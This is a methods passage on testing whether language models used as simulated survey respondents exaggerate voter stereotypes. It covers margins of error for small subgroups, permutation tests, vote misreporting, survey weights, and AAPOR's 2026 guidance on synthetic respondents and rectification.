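The 2024 ANES, part of a file released in February 2026, has the data needed for this test, and Kumagae and Kaneko used 5,453 of its respondents. It is a fair test for a model such as GPT-4.1, whose training data ended before the election. The training data of models released in late 2026 probably include the result and much of the analysis, so testing those models requires voters from the 2026 midterms. In the midterms, voters in different places choose between different candidates, so the prompt has to name the candidates and the regression has to account for the state or district.

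### How small a group can be

For a share s among n people, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n).

Shor and colleagues' data include 121 Black Republicans, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,070 Black Republicans, which at that survey's rate means interviewing about 156,000 people. Qi and colleagues exclude groups with fewer than 30 respondents, but this cutoff still allows margins of up to 18 points. With small groups, a researcher can detect a large stereotype, like the one in the invented example, but not a modest one.

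Results differ even between two samples of people. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, the share of variation explained by party was 1.01 to 1.20 times as large in one human sample as in another, so a model with a ratio of 1.1 would be within that range. Splitting the survey in half and comparing the halves gives a similar benchmark for each step of this procedure.

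The worst error among many small groups can be large just by chance, so Qi and colleagues shuffled gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times. Each shuffle keeps every person's vote and prediction together and leaves the size of each subgroup and the overall error for each race unchanged. The shuffles therefore show how large the worst error gets when gender is unrelated to the errors.

The p-value is the proportion of shuffles with a worst error at least as large as the real one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0.010 in 2012, 0.025 in 2016 and 1.00 in 2020.

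In 2020 the worst error was 14.3 points, among 42 Native American women, or a net 6 votes too many for Biden. The 47 Native American men also had a net 6 too many. Any other division of those 12 votes between groups of these sizes makes the worst error larger, so every shuffle gave a worst error of at least 14.3 points, which is why the result is 1.00. The test therefore gives no evidence that the error differs by gender. It doesn't show that the error for Native Americans as a whole is due to chance, because the shuffling never changes that error.

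A proposed version of this test would look for errors specific to Black Republicans. The researcher would shuffle race among Republicans with the same party strength and ideology, then compare the real difference between Black and white voters' errors with the shuffled differences. A general lean against Republicans would remain in every shuffle, so it wouldn't count as a racial error.

### When the survey is wrong

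Some people misreport their vote. If a fraction m of a group does so at random, a true Republican share s becomes

reported share = s + m(1 − 2s).

Random misreporting moves every reported share towards 50%, so an accurate model looks too extreme. In the invented example, misreporting by about 3% of white Republicans and 2% of white Democrats would turn true shares of 97% and 4% into the reported 94% and 6%. The model's party weight would then be correct, although it looked 1.2 times too large. The result for race would still hold, because random misreporting by 3% of Black Republicans would put their true share at about 71%, far from the model's 45%.

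American voter files record who voted but not for whom, so nobody can check individual choices. Neruda and colleagues instead compared the simulated votes, the votes people claimed in the survey, and the official results by region and district. If the claimed votes and the predictions both differ from the official results in the same direction, the error may come from the survey. Official totals don't break votes down by race and party, so this comparison is more useful for diagnosing overall leans than errors about particular groups.

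Step 1 also left out ideology, which was in the profiles and so belongs in both regressions. Including it shrinks the survey's race weight among the invented Republicans from −1.90 to −1.45, because part of the original weight reflected the larger share of moderates among Black Republicans. The model's race weight is −3.8 for conservatives and −3.1 for moderates, so the exaggeration is 2.1 to 2.6 times, not 1.9.

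Both regressions should use the same survey weights, which make a sample resemble the population. Qi and colleagues left them out, so their group shares describe the people interviewed, not the electorate. Weighting corrects this but makes the estimates less precise, because it reduces the effective sample size to (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. If the effective sample size falls from 121 to 80, the margin of error grows from 9 to 11 points.

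### The pollsters' guidance

Rothschild and colleagues wrote the task force's May 2026 guidance for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters. The guidance uses four criteria: validity (does the system do the intended task?), performance (how well?), sensitivity (do small changes matter?) and reliability (do repeated runs agree?). They set no universal thresholds but want researchers to choose measures and acceptable limits before using a system in earnest. Here, that means deciding beforehand how far a weight or slope may differ from the survey's.

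Much of the guidance supports the steps above. It says that synthetic answers should resemble those of real people from the target population and not merely reproduce stereotypes. Under the guidance, future evaluations are expected to examine correlations and interactions between subgroups, and the race-by-party terms measure such interactions. The guidance also says that success on a past survey may not carry over to new events, partly because the survey or its results may have been in the training data. Step 4 should use several wordings because, according to the guidance, describing people in the first or third person, or by name instead of by an explicit label, can change the results.

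The guidance doesn't define a stereotype or distinguish demographic stereotypes from partisan ones. Its main practical recommendation is to interview at least some real people alongside the simulation. Researchers can use those interviews to correct the synthetic estimates, which *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* calls rectification. In its simplest form, the corrected share is the average prediction for everyone plus the average of (reported vote − prediction) among the people interviewed. If a model's estimate for Black Republicans is 25 points too low, rectification can correct the estimate for the group. It won't show which Black Republicans are likely to vote Democratic, so steps 1 and 2 should use the uncorrected predictions.

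The disclosure rules are less demanding than the evaluation chapter. Researchers who use AI as a respondent would have to say what the AI did, how many humans answered, and whether and how anyone validated the output. As of May 2026, the association's members had not voted on adding these rules to its code. The rules deliberately prescribe no validation method, because the right one depends on the task and will change with the technology. A firm could therefore comply by reporting that its simulated total matched a recent poll. The invented model would pass that check, because its overall Republican share is within a point of the survey's.
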